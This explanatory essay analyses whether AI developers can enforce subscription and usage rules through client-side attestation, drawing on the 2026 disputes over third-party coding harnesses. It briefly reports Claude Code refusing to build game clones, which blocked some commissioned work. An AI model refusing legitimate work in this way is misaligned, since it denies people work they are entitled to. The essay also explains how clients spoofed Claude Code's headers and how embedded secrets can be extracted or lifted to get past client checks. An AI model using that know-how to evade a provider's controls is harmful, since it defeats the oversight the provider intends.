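# Can AI developers enforce usage policies through client-side attestation?

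## What client-side attestation is and what it would have to prove

Client-side attestation is evidence, produced on a user's own machine, that a request to a server comes from a particular, unmodified program. Phone makers and game publishers have relied on such checks for years. AI developers now have a reason to want them too, because they sell access on terms that depend partly on which software the customer uses, and they want their prices, safety features and usage rules to hold when that software runs on someone else's computer.

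The July 2026 blog post *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (Invidious Musings, 2026) describes a subscriber to Anthropic's Claude models who signed in from Pi, a coding program that Anthropic does not make. Pi displayed a warning that use through a third-party program "draws from extra usage and is billed per token", outside the limits of the plan. In Anthropic's own coding program, Claude Code, the same account would have drawn on the plan. The bill therefore depended on which program sent the request, and Anthropic's servers had to determine that remotely. This is easy when a program sends its own name, but much harder when an unapproved program sends the name of an approved one, which security engineers call spoofing.

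The model runs on the developer's servers, where it takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file or run a test on the customer's machine. A program called a harness does that work. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, describes it as "the software scaffold around an agent". Anthropic writes in its glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." "Client" is a broader term for any software on the user's side that sends requests to the developer's servers, even a ten-line script.

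*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's harness, communicates with the server. The harness turns the user's request into a prompt, adds instructions and a list of tools, and sends everything to the server. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to run a tool, such as a shell command. The harness runs the command locally, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text again, possibly hundreds of times before the task ends. The server writes the system message at the start of the prompt, but the client supplies the instructions and tools. The server therefore receives text with a credential attached, and most of what that text reveals about the client was supplied by the client. Codex CLI is open source, so anyone can read how it assembles a request.

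The credential is usually either an API key, which is billed by use, or a subscription login, which comes with a flat-rate plan. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) defines an API key as a static credential that authenticates software to an outside service. With a subscription login, the user signs in through the OAuth standard, and the client receives a token that represents the account. Under a flat rate, heavy use costs the developer money and the customer nothing extra, so the developer has more reason to care which program is sending the requests. On its *Legal and compliance* page, Anthropic reserves subscription logins for "ordinary use of Claude Code and other native Anthropic applications" and directs people who build products on Claude to API keys.

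A login token identifies an account, and any client that holds the token can present it. *OAuth 2.0 for Native Apps* (Denniss and Bradley, 2017), the internet's guidance on sign-in for installed software, rules out accepting a secret hidden in the approved client as proof of the client's identity, because any user can inspect their own copy and learn the secret that every copy shares.

### One exchange, step by step

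Remote attestation is the general method by which one computer learns what another is running. Its standard vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published in January 2023 as RFC 9334. The architecture defines roles separately from machines, so one company or server can play several roles.

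| Role | Job | In the coding case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The subscriber's machine, with the harness on it |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence | The AI developer's server |
| Relying party | Acts on the verdict, for instance by granting access | The AI developer's server again |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce sound evidence | The maker of the machine or its chip |
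| Reference value provider | Supplies the known-good measurements | The AI developer, which built the harness |

Anthropic already runs such an exchange for apps that other companies build on its models. Its *App Attest for iOS and macOS apps* describes the sequence. An app on an iPhone or a Mac first asks Anthropic for a challenge, which RATS calls a nonce. The nonce is an unpredictable number that guards against replay, because a signed answer containing it cannot be older than the number.

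The device's attesting environment, which is separate from the app, then examines the app and signs the result as evidence. Here Apple's App Attest service does this, and only on hardware with a Secure Enclave, a walled-off section of the chip. Anthropic checks that the attestation comes from a genuine, unmodified build of an app that its maker registered beforehand. If it does, Anthropic issues a one-hour access token that works only for queries to the model, and bills the app's maker for them. The app ships with no API key for a user to find.

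Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, ran a small version of the same logic on one workstation and tried to fool it. The attester used a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that records measurements of what a computer has loaded and signs them on request. A fresh report from a machine in the expected state passed. A report failed when Sokolov changed the measurement that stood for the AI model, an old report failed against a new nonce, and a forged record of the agent's action failed when attached to a valid report. But the TPM was a software emulator, and the verifier accepted it because it did not check for a manufacturer's endorsement. Sokolov presents the run only as a demonstration of the protocol. Without an endorser to vouch for the component that signs, the other checks can all work as designed and still accept a fake.

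A version of client-side attestation for sign-in is close to becoming a standard. In *OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026), an IETF draft from October, each installed copy of a client generates its own key pair. The copy sends evidence to a "client attester", normally a server run by the client's maker, and receives a signed statement tied to that key. At sign-in, it presents the statement with fresh proof that it holds the key. The token that renews a session is also bound to the key, so a program without the key cannot use a copied token. This targets the weakness in the subscription login. However, the draft does not specify what evidence the attester should collect, and it says servers should rely on the attester's claims only as far as they trust the attester. It also allows a client without a backend to act as its own attester.

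### The owner as adversary

Attestation often serves the person or firm that owns the equipment. A network operator wants to keep compromised laptops off the network, and a power company wants its controllers to obey only authorised software. In one use case that Birkholz and colleagues list, attestation instead serves a manufacturer that sells a device containing a machine-learning model and wants to hide the model's details from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves".

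An AI developer that checks a subscriber's harness is in the manufacturer's position. The subscriber chooses the operating system, holds administrator rights and can study the harness for as long as they like. Birkholz and colleagues say that in many cases, such as mobile phones, the owner of the attesting device must be unable to extract or alter its keys. They also say that physical possession of a device makes further attacks possible, so a verifier may trust a machine on its own premises but distrust an identical one held by someone else.

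Two recent designs for AI agents have a business prove something to its customer, the reverse of client-side attestation. In *Omega*, the system that *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) proposes, the user sends the nonce and the cloud provider has to prove which models and agent code it is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) has the company behind an agent prove to the user that a known safety filter processed each reply. In both, the business wants the customer's trust and chooses its hardware for the purpose. A subscriber at home has no comparable incentive, and the developer has no say in what computer the subscriber buys. The harness would also be supplying the evidence about itself, a problem Sokolov notes in any system that reports on itself.

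This adversary may be a paying subscriber with a real account rather than a criminal. The subscriber who tried Pi preferred the interface of OpenCode, another harness outside Anthropic's approved list, to that of Claude Code. On a company laptop, the employer owns the machine, not the user, and may support the developer's restrictions. Anthropic offers managed settings for Claude Code that an IT department installs and individual users cannot override. Enforcement is harder when an individual subscriber uses a personal machine.

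### Genuine program, honest machine, permitted use

People who call for attestation tend to conflate three questions: whether the program is genuine, whether the machine running it can be trusted, and whether the use is permitted.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) addresses only whether the program is genuine. In its simulated system for agents that work across organisations, a monitor checks the agent just before the model runs. It compares the agent's model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt (a short fingerprint that changes when the text changes) with approved values. The checks are unsigned comparisons that run in the same process, and they cover neither the program file nor the host computer. The paper argues that a signature would add nothing because no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement. That is fair for a simulation, but on a subscriber's machine a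 separate, untrusted party does produce the measurement.

The machine must be trustworthy because a measurement is only as reliable as the layer that takes it. Birkholz and colleagues describe the usual solution, a chain of measurements that starts with code in read-only memory. That code measures the bootloader before it starts, the bootloader measures the core of the operating system, and the operating system can then measure an application. If an owner subverts a lower layer, the reports from every layer above it may be false, including a fingerprint that matches the genuine harness. A smaller gap is that evidence describes the machine at the moment of measurement, and the machine's state can change immediately afterwards.

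Even if attestation proves that a genuine copy of Claude Code is running on a trustworthy machine, it doesn't show who is using the program or how. The user may have borrowed the account. They may be running the program from scripts all night, in a non-interactive mode that Anthropic documents, at a volume that hardly fits the phrase "ordinary, individual usage" in its terms. They may be asking for something the usage policy forbids. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an employer that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. According to Anthropic's page on App Attest, the service "identifies your app, not the person using it". Sokolov keeps separate verdicts on the platform and the authorisation because either can fail while the other passes.

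### Four kinds of rule

What a developer needs from attestation depends on the rule it wants to enforce.

Price and plan limits come closest to being purely about software. If a flat-rate plan covers only approved clients, compliance depends on which client the customer uses, and the 2026 blocks on unapproved clients were largely about this. Identifying the client does not settle compliance with other terms. Anthropic also forbids customers to resell Claude usage or to pay for it on their end users' behalf, and a reseller can do either with an unmodified copy of Claude Code.

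Rules about who may use the model concern users' identity and location. Subscription logins are for people who bought a plan, and a developer may want to exclude whole countries. Checks on the user's machine can gather evidence about both, but with some loss of trust. *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code* (Hale, 2026) reports that China accused Claude Code of spying on enterprises and tracking users' locations, while Anthropic defended the practice as necessary for security. Birkholz and colleagues had already warned that attestation evidence can reveal a good deal about a device and its users. The machine's owner can also falsify the location that an ordinary program reads from it, just as they can falsify a program's name.

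Enforcing rules about what a model may be used for may depend on the client, even though the forbidden content is in the request itself. In October 2026, users found that Claude Code had begun refusing to recreate existing video games. According to *Claude Code reportedly blocks game clones*, the rule came from Anthropic's servers as a setting, and Claude Code then inserted it into the model's instructions. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reports that the company confirmed the limits, and Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, reports complaints from developers that the rule also blocked commissioned work. If this account of how the rule reached the model is right, a harness that left the text out would not pass the rule on. Anthropic could instead enforce the same rule on its servers or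 train it into the model.

Safety features inside the harness are the hardest to define. They include prompts that ask the user before the agent acts, a sandbox that confines its commands, and logs of what it did. All of these run on the subscriber's machine, and the genuine program lets the subscriber change many of them. Anthropic's glossary lists a permission mode named "bypassPermissions" and an option to replace the entire system prompt. Even the default settings leave gaps. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) reports that an Anthropic interface now gives organisations the transcripts of Claude Code sessions but omits local configurations and hooks, which are commands that users set to run automatically at fixed points.

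Evidence that the harness is genuine therefore does not show that its safety features were on. The guardrail design shows what proving that would require. Its safety filter is part of the measured program, every input and output passes through the filter, and for each reply the hardware signs a new report that includes a hash of the reply. The company that runs the agent also has to place it in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that shields code from the rest of the machine. A coding harness would need the equivalent on the subscriber's own computer, and the files and commands it works on would need the same protection.

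## How AI developers restricted their services to approved clients in 2026

Price and plan limits caused most of the disputes between AI developers and their customers in 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all sold flat-rate plans that cost heavy users far less than paying by the token, and some subscribers to each wanted to use those plans in third-party software. Anthropic and Google tried to prevent this and backed down several times, while OpenAI mostly allowed it.

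### January to March: blocks, suspensions and a legal request

By 9 January, Claude subscribers were reporting that OpenCode and another unapproved client, Clawdbot, had stopped connecting. OpenCode had been spoofing Claude Code. According to VentureBeat, it sent headers (labels attached to a web request) that made Anthropic's servers treat it as the company's own program. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, soon confirmed that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". VentureBeat later described Anthropic's technique as "client fingerprinting".

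Anthropic's abuse filters automatically banned some accounts in the process. Shihipar acknowledged the error, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that by 10 January the company had lifted every ban it knew the change had triggered, but the block stayed in place. On the first day, the developer Devin Riegle posted a workaround, a patch that he expected to "get us working for a while". OpenCode's makers meanwhile launched their own $200-a-month tier, which reportedly reached Claude through a business API connection instead of subscribers' logins.

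Shihipar said the main reason was that unapproved harnesses were hard to support. They produced unusual traffic and sent no telemetry, the usage data that a client reports to its maker, so Anthropic's engineers had trouble diagnosing faults and setting rate limits. VentureBeat adds that users often blame the model when the harness is at fault. These are real problems, but they do not explain why Anthropic allowed the same harness once its user paid by the token. Anthropic named the API as the supported route, yet OpenCode would send Anthropic no more telemetry with an API key than with a subscription login.

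In February Anthropic added the restriction to Claude Code's documentation. According to Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*, the new text barred the use of tokens from Free, Pro or Max accounts "in any other product, tool, or service", developers protested, and Anthropic replied that nothing was changing. The ban on reusing tokens was not new, since Shihipar had cited the terms of service in January. But a subscriber who used a plan login to run the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, could easily have read the new wording as a ban on that too.

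Google went further the same month and suspended accounts. Some subscribers to plans that include its coding product, Antigravity, such as the $250-a-month AI Ultra, had used the Antigravity login to run OpenClaw on Google's Gemini models. OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot, is an open-source program that keeps an AI agent working around the clock and takes instructions through messaging apps. Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, wrote that a surge of "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for other customers and that Google had needed a quick way to cut it off. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that in many of the blocked accounts, over 90% of the traffic came through proxies instead of from Antigravity. This suggests that Google identified the accounts from traffic patterns on its own servers, without evidence from users' machines.

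Users complained that they had received no warning, and Mohan conceded that some had not known they were breaking the terms. Mohan and a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that Google had cut off only Antigravity, but several users said they had lost their whole Google accounts, and others reported losing Gemini CLI, Google's command-line harness. DeepakNess (2026), in *Google bans users for using Antigravity with OpenClaw*, cites a user who said Google had disabled his entire account after he connected his Gmail to OpenClaw, though he had never used OpenClaw with Antigravity. These are users' own reports on social media, and some of the suspensions may have had other causes.

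On 27 February Google restored access for everyone whose Antigravity account it had restricted for using third-party tools. A post in the developer forum thread *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?* announced "a system-wide automated unban". Google still prohibited these tools, and its FAQ now listed Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenCode as examples. It also continued to enforce the rule. In *Appeal request for Antigravity CLI (agy) 403 PERMISSION_DENIED / ToS suspension*, a suspended user explains that he had kept using Gemini through OpenCode because he thought the rule covered only OpenClaw.

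On 19 March, Anthropic sent a legal request to OpenCode, and Dax Raad, OpenCode's creator, merged a change that removed support for Claude subscriptions. Bob (2026) reports in *Why Anthropic Sent a Legal Request to OpenCode* that it deleted the plugin that handled Anthropic sign-in, a prompt file written for Claude, the Claude Code headers, and Anthropic's entry in the list of model providers. The summary of the change, quoted in FeedBagel's *GitHub Pull Request*, attributes the removal to "legal requests". The change drew 18 approving and 540 disapproving reactions on GitHub, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*.

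The list of deleted parts suggests that January's block did not permanently disable them. Two months after Anthropic tightened its safeguards, OpenCode was still shipping the sign-in plugin and the Claude Code headers, which its makers would have had little reason to keep if they had stopped working for good. The legal demand got a known project to stop distributing the code, which the technical check had not done. But OpenCode is open source, so anyone who already had a copy could keep the deleted parts.

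### April to October: from blocking to billing

On 3 April Anthropic announced a different approach in an email to subscribers, which firloop posted in *Tell HN*. From noon Pacific time on 4 April, plan limits would no longer cover "third-party harnesses including OpenClaw". Subscribers could still sign in to such programs with their Claude accounts but would pay for "extra usage", a pay-as-you-go option billed separately. Anthropic would start with OpenClaw and extend the rule to other harnesses. It offered each subscriber a one-time credit equal to a month's fee, discounts of up to 30% on extra usage bought in advance, and a refund for anyone who wanted to leave.

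Anthropic's stated reason had shifted from support to load. In the email, it wrote that "these tools put an outsized strain on our systems". Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told customers, "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" (quoted in Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, tried to negotiate and said he won a one-week delay. He accused Anthropic of copying open-source features and then locking open source out.

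Cherny also gave a technical reason, which VentureBeat (2026) explains. A harness resends the whole text at every step, so the server can save much of the work by reusing what it has already processed, a technique called prompt caching. Anthropic designed Claude Code to reuse as much as possible, but outside harnesses often lost this saving. Of Anthropic's reasons, this one bears most directly on the client, because two programs that use the same number of tokens can cost the company very different amounts. But Anthropic can detect on its own servers when a request fails to reuse earlier work, so it could charge more for inefficient requests whichever program sent them.

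Under the April rule, Anthropic still had to distinguish between clients, now to decide what to charge. Subscribers also still had a reason to disguise their client, because usage from a harness that passed for Claude Code would again count against their plan. Axios reports that Steinberger shared workarounds after the change.

In May Anthropic announced that it would replace the arrangement on 15 June. Each paid plan would gain a monthly credit for "programmatic" use, worth $20 on Pro, $100 on the smaller Max plan and $200 on the larger one. Usage would be deducted from the credit at API prices, and any unused credit would expire at the end of the month. OpenClaw users would regain some allowance within their plan. But the credit would also be the only allowance for uses that plan limits had covered until then, including Claude Code's own non-interactive mode (the command "claude -p"). Zed,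 which makes a code editor, warned its customers that running Claude Code inside the editor would no longer draw on their plan limits.

In April the price depended on whose program sent the request, but under the May plan it would depend on whether a person was typing, so even requests from Anthropic's own software could be charged the higher price. Proof that a request came from a genuine, unmodified copy of Claude Code would not have been enough to determine which allowance to charge. Anthropic would also have had to know how the subscriber was running the program.

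Developers disliked the plan. Theo Browne, who makes T3 Code, one of the affected tools, told users of such tools that their usage had been cut by a factor of 25. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free Codex use at about the same time. Anthropic paused the change on 15 June, the day it was due to take effect. According to Digital Applied (2026), the company said it was reworking the plan and promised notice before any future change.

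The pause's effect on outside harnesses is unclear. In its 15 June update, Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* lists "third-party app usage" among the things that still draw on subscription limits. Yet in July the subscriber who tried Pi saw a warning that such use "draws from extra usage". The two are consistent if "third-party app" means software that runs Claude Code or the Agent SDK underneath, as Zed can, while Pi used the login directly and so stayed under the April rule. This is an inference from how the products work. Anthropic's help page does not make the distinction, and a subscriber reading it could reasonably expect Pi to draw on the plan.

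On 7 October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans. Subscribers can spend them on the API, the Agent SDK or "claude -p" when they run these with an API key. If they sign in with their plan login instead, the Agent SDK and "claude -p" still draw on their plan limits, as before. The May proposal also included a monthly credit for programmatic use, but that credit would have replaced an existing allowance rather than adding to it. The October credits also give Anthropic a way to steer subscribers toward API keys, the credential it prefers for automated work, without having to detect anything.

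### The terms at the start of December

In the version of its legal page stored in November, Anthropic forbids other developers to offer a Claude sign-in inside their own applications, route requests through plan credentials on their users' behalf, or collect or store session tokens. The page permits users to sign in to Claude Code with their own subscription, even when another company's platform hosts it, but the host must run the program unmodified and may not disable any of its sign-in methods. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce these rules without prior notice.

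Anthropic's legal page is not fully consistent with its billing. The April email told subscribers that they could keep using outside harnesses with their Claude login if they paid for extra usage, and the Pi user was charged rather than refused. But the legal page does not allow the makers of such harnesses to offer the login at all, so a subscriber can apparently pay for a use that the tool's maker has no permission to provide.

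Google adopted a similar position after a suspension unrelated to outside clients alarmed developers. On 28 November a developer named Noah posted that Google had disabled his whole account while he was trying to use Antigravity. In its notice, Google accused him of using several accounts, possibly through a bot, to break its policies. The post spread quickly, and other developers asked whether it was safe to use Gemini with the same account they used for email.

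Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" caused by its systems against account hijacking. Mohan explained that Noah had left the account idle for a long time and then activated a trial on it, and that this combination triggered the systems. In IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also attributes the suspension to "automated account security signals, not Antigravity usage". Google restored the account within about a day and promised to let more people unlock theirs by text message.

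The incident is evidence about automated suspension in general, not about checks on clients. Still, developers immediately believed that Google had punished someone for using the wrong tool, a reasonable guess after February. The incident also showed that a mistaken ban can do much more harm when the login for a coding tool opens the same account as email and photographs. A customer wrongly banned by Google may lose access to years of correspondence, at least until an appeal succeeds, while one wrongly banned by Anthropic loses only Claude.

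On 1 December Google rewrote the Antigravity terms. *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026) describes two changes. Violations now affect only access to Antigravity, and users can appeal. Other harnesses and interfaces are allowed to run the unmodified Antigravity harness, including in its non-interactive mode. Google still bans sharing or pooling accounts, bare proxies to the model, and software that takes the login token and uses it directly.

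The second change settled a question developers had been asking for some time, which was whether their own programs could launch Google's official one. An earlier version of Google's terms forbade "using the Service in connection with products not provided by us" and gave OpenClaw as an example. On Google's developer forum, someone told shindgew that launching the official program was fine as long as nobody extracted or forwarded its tokens. But in another thread, *Is invoking the official Antigravity CLI (agy --print)*, a developer with nearly the same question pointed out that the clause could cover any program that starts Antigravity, even an ordinary terminal window. The developer asked for an official answer, because other forum users had said only that it was fine and that the terms were clear.

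Anthropic and Google have adopted nearly the same rule. An outside program may start the developer's own harness, pass it a task and read the result, provided that the harness is unmodified and does not share the login credentials. Client-side attestation is supposed to prove roughly that these conditions are met, but its purpose is broader. If another program may run the approved client all night, a genuine client no longer implies that a person is using it, and the developer has to limit the volume of use in some other way.

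### OpenAI's opposite choice

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI let subscribers use their plans in third-party clients. In January, days after Anthropic's block, OpenCode worked with OpenAI to release a version that ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers could use with their plans. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* dates OpenAI's formal partnerships with the harnesses OpenCode, OpenHands and RooCode to about February. Zed tells its customers that they can sign in with a ChatGPT account and use their Codex allowance in the editor's own agent.

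Manifest's *ChatGPT Plus* quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, as saying that the outside clients Pi and OpenCode each accounted for about 5% of the traffic. Manifest, which sells software in this market, estimates that a $20 plan bought $100 to $200 worth of tokens, so OpenAI was also selling tokens through its plan at a steep discount. OpenAI either simply accepted that cost or did so to win over developers whom Anthropic had annoyed. Manifest expects the generosity to end at some point.

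*OpenAI Clarifies Codex Limits* reports Sottiaux's explanation that OpenAI's anti-fraud systems target people who turn a subscription into an API and share or resell the access. Subscribers who sign in through Pi or OpenCode are unaffected. OpenAI's rule concerns who is using the plan, so the company does not need to know which honest client a subscriber prefers. Codex CLI is also open source, so OpenAI could hardly have kept secret what a genuine request looks like.

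### How large the price gap was

In January, VentureBeat quoted a Hacker News user, dfabulich, who said that a month of Claude Code could easily use tokens that would have cost more than $1,000 through the API. Commentators repeated this figure. The most expensive Max plan cost $200. VentureBeat reports that commenters compared the plan to an all-you-can-eat buffet where Anthropic, through Claude Code, controls how fast people eat.

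The comment was about Claude Code, Anthropic's own client, so anyone who used the approved program heavily could exploit the gap between plan and API prices. The choice of client was therefore at most a rough guide to who would do so. Mark Jaquith, a developer, asked in January why Anthropic would object to outside clients when subscribers paid the same fee and faced the same usage caps either way.

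The same objection came up in the discussion under firloop's post. A commenter, goosejuice, wrote that Claude Code has its own command for running tasks on a loop and can exhaust a plan just as easily, so it did not matter which program used the tokens. The best answer came from another commenter, jmalicki, who replied that a flat-rate plan works only because most people use a small part of what it allows, perhaps 15%, while an always-on agent uses nearly all of it. On this view, the caps are there for occasional bursts, and a plan that everyone exhausted would lose money. The percentage is a guess, but the reasoning applies to any flat-rate service. It doesn't answer goosejuice's point about Claude Code, though, and Anthropic partly conceded that point in the May proposal, since it intended to meter automated use of its own tools as well.

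Other estimates of the gap are larger and less credible. The Next Web reported that one OpenClaw agent could use the equivalent of $1,000 to $5,000 in API costs in a single day. That would be at least $30,000 a month, which is hard to reconcile with the same article's statement that heavy users paid about a fifth of the API price. The daily figure may describe an agent with no limits, since a subscriber's agent would reach the plan's five-hour and weekly caps long before using that much. At Google, a forum user put the discount on Antigravity at 60% to 90% against Google Cloud's listed prices. A gap of about five to one, in line with the $200 and $1,000 figures, is the most defensible estimate for heavy use and is large enough to explain most of what Anthropic and Google did.

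### Which rules the companies were enforcing

Price was the main reason developers restricted their services to approved clients. Anthropic first refused outside harnesses, then charged for them separately, then proposed a fixed credit, and each policy determined how much a subscriber paid. In March, Google advised people who wanted to use another coding agent with Gemini to get an API key. Load is closely related to price, because if every heavy user had paid API rates, a surge in demand would have brought in the money to serve it, although demand could still have exceeded the supply of chips in the short term.

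Support was a secondary reason for the restrictions, and apparently a sincere one. Developers cited it most in January, but by April they were citing capacity instead.

The companies hardly mentioned safety when explaining these restrictions. VentureBeat noted in February that Google had not presented its suspensions as a security issue, even though OpenClaw had a record of security problems. Telemetry could in principle help a developer spot misuse, but Shihipar tied it to debugging, rate limits and support. The strongest evidence against a safety motive is that both companies let anyone with a paid API key run OpenClaw or OpenCode on Claude or Gemini, without the permission prompts or sandboxing that the developer's own harness provides. To keep those protections in place, the companies would have had to close the API route as well.

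Rules about who may use a model played some part. VentureBeat reports that in the same week as the January block, staff at Elon Musk's AI company xAI lost access to Claude, which they had been using through the code editor Cursor. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use the service to build a competing product. Checking whether the program was genuine would not have detected the breach, because Cursor was a legitimate customer running legitimate software, and the breach depended on who the users were and what they were building.

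## Checks that rest on software alone

A developer that charges by client has to identify which client sent each request, and on most personal computers it can do this only with software. It can read the name the client reports, compare the request with those from its own harness, or look for a value that only its own harness should be able to compute. These checks need no special hardware, so the developer can deliver them to every customer in an ordinary update.

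### The name a client declares

A client usually identifies itself in a header on each request. At an OAuth sign-in it also sends a "client_id", a label that the developer assigned to the program at registration. Nothing ties either value to the program that sent it, so the developer learns only what the client's author chose to send.

Okta (2022), a company that sells sign-in services, calls spoofing at sign-in "client impersonation". As a defence, Denniss and Bradley's sign-in standard recommends that a server ask the user for consent again when it cannot be sure of the client's identity, even if the user has approved the same client_id before. This protects a user whom a malicious program is trying to deceive, but it does not help a developer whose subscriber installed the impersonating client on purpose and will approve it every time.

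Denniss and Bradley also let a server accept evidence of an app's identity from the operating system. Some systems assign a web address to one app and deliver the sign-in response only to that app. This evidence is weaker on a personal computer, where the subscriber usually controls the operating system.

Declared names are still useful, because most client makers have no reason to give a false one. OpenAI could measure how much Codex traffic came from Pi and OpenCode, presumably because neither project had anything to gain by hiding its name. A developer that bans a client gives that client's users a reason to adopt an approved name, and so loses an accurate count of which clients people use. A false name is also hard to explain as an accident, which helps a developer argue that an imitation was deliberate.

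### Patterns in the traffic

The developer can also compare the whole request with what the approved client normally sends. It can check the headers, the instructions and list of tools in the prompt, the telemetry that should accompany the request, and how well successive requests reuse earlier work. An outside harness will differ from Claude Code somewhere unless its author has worked to remove the differences. A close match is therefore evidence that the approved client sent the request, but only statistical evidence.

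The evidence is better when all honest clients behave alike. Denniss and Bradley make this point about sign-in windows. If every honest app opens the user's normal browser, an app that shows a fake browser is provably malicious. A malicious app is harder to spot when honest apps also show their own windows, because it doesn't need to fake a browser.

Claude Code's traffic varies widely because customers choose different settings and install updates at different times. A comparison strict enough to keep out close imitations would also turn away paying customers with unusual settings.

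When most customers are honest, even a check with a small error rate can flag more honest customers than offenders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a million accounts, that 1% of them use an unapproved client, and that the check catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 9,500 offenders and 9,900 honest customers. That may be tolerable if flagged customers only get a warning, but the check is a poor basis for automatic bans, such as those Anthropic had to reverse in January.

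The main limit is that the client supplies every part of the pattern, and more accurate statistics would not remove it. A subscriber who runs the approved client on their own machine is entitled to see what it sends, so a careful imitator can in principle learn the pattern and reproduce it. The volume and hours of use are harder to disguise, but they show how the customer behaves, not which client they use.

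### A value computed inside the client

For stronger evidence than how a request looks, a developer can put a secret in its client, along with a routine that combines the secret with each request to produce a short value. The server checks that the value matches the request, so a value copied onto a different request fails. A correct value shows that the sender could use both the routine and the secret. If another program can use them too, a correct value doesn't show that the approved client sent the request.

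Claude Code has a check of this kind, which the public learned of through a packaging mistake. *Inside Claude Code* explains that companies with closed source code normally use a tool to scramble the files before release. On 30 March 2026, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a source map, a file that translates the scrambled code back into the original. Chaofan Shou, an intern at Solayer Labs, found it and posted the recovered code, more than 512,000 lines across 1,900 files. Anthropic confirmed the leak and withdrew the package, but by then people had copied the code more than 40,000 times.

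By 31 March, developers reading the leaked files had found that Claude Code's requests could carry an attestation value, which Anthropic's server can check. Native code, compiled separately from the program's JavaScript, computes the value just before a request leaves the machine. This code is part of Anthropic's private version of Bun, the software that runs Claude Code's JavaScript. The leaked files revealed the check's existence and purpose but did not include the native code's source. Every customer who installs a version with the check still has the compiled code.

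One developer, who published an analysis that day, compared the feature to digital rights management (DRM), which restricts copying of films and games, and doubted that it would stop a determined third-party client for long. The released code also contained a feature meant to spoil recordings of Claude Code's traffic for rivals who might train models on them. The developer thought the real protection against such rivals was probably legal rather than technical.

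The person who made that judgement could read the client's code but not the server's, and was writing within hours. OpenCode's removal of Claude sign-in after the legal request twelve days earlier gives the judgement some support. But the released code does not show when Anthropic first switched on the attestation feature or how many customers it covered. Anthropic may have sent lawyers because the check was too weak, or the check may have been too new to have had much effect by then.

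### A secret that the user holds

A company can protect a password on its own server by keeping outsiders out of the server, but it can't protect a secret inside a harness this way. Every time the client sends a request, the user's processor has to use the secret, or some equivalent of it, to compute the value. The user can run the program as often as they like and observe it while it runs, so they can in principle recover whatever the program uses.

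*Technical Risks of Reverse Engineering and Unauthorized Code Modification*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, applies this to phone apps. An adversary who has an app's compiled code can reverse and modify it with easily available tools, however unreadable the code is. OWASP adds that the usual secure coding techniques are irrelevant here. Those techniques protect a program against hostile input from outside, but here the threat is the person running it.

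Giving each installed copy its own secret would help a little. Denniss and Bradley treat installed apps as unable to keep a secret, except those that obtain a separate one for each installation. A leaked secret would then expose only one account, and the developer could cancel it. The server would still have to verify that the program requesting a new secret was genuine, and if it can only do so through software, the developer faces the same problem as before.

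An attacker may not need to recover the secret. *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021) reports an industry-wide break of the standard that chip-design software uses to protect encrypted designs. It distinguishes resisting key extraction from resisting code lifting, in which someone copies the whole protected routine and uses it elsewhere without learning the key. A scheme that resists only key extraction "might not offer any security at all". An AI developer has the same problem because its server can check only whether the value is correct, not whether it came from the approved client or a lifted routine.

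### What the theory of obfuscation rules out

The obvious response is to make the routine so hard to understand that nobody can extract anything from it or separate it from the rest of the program. Software companies already obfuscate code for this purpose, and cryptographers have asked whether obfuscation could ever be as dependable as encryption.

In 2001 Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, gave the ideal a precise form, which they called a "virtual black box". Anything that someone can efficiently compute from the obfuscated program, they could also compute by feeding inputs to the original and reading its outputs. Stated formally, for every efficient attacker A who receives the obfuscated version O(C) of a program C, there must be an efficient simulator S that can only query C, such that

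|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(n) = 1]| ≤ α(n)

Here n is the size of C, the superscript means that S can submit inputs to C and see the outputs, and α shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n. The definition requires very little secrecy, because it only covers attackers trying to answer a yes-or-no question about the program.

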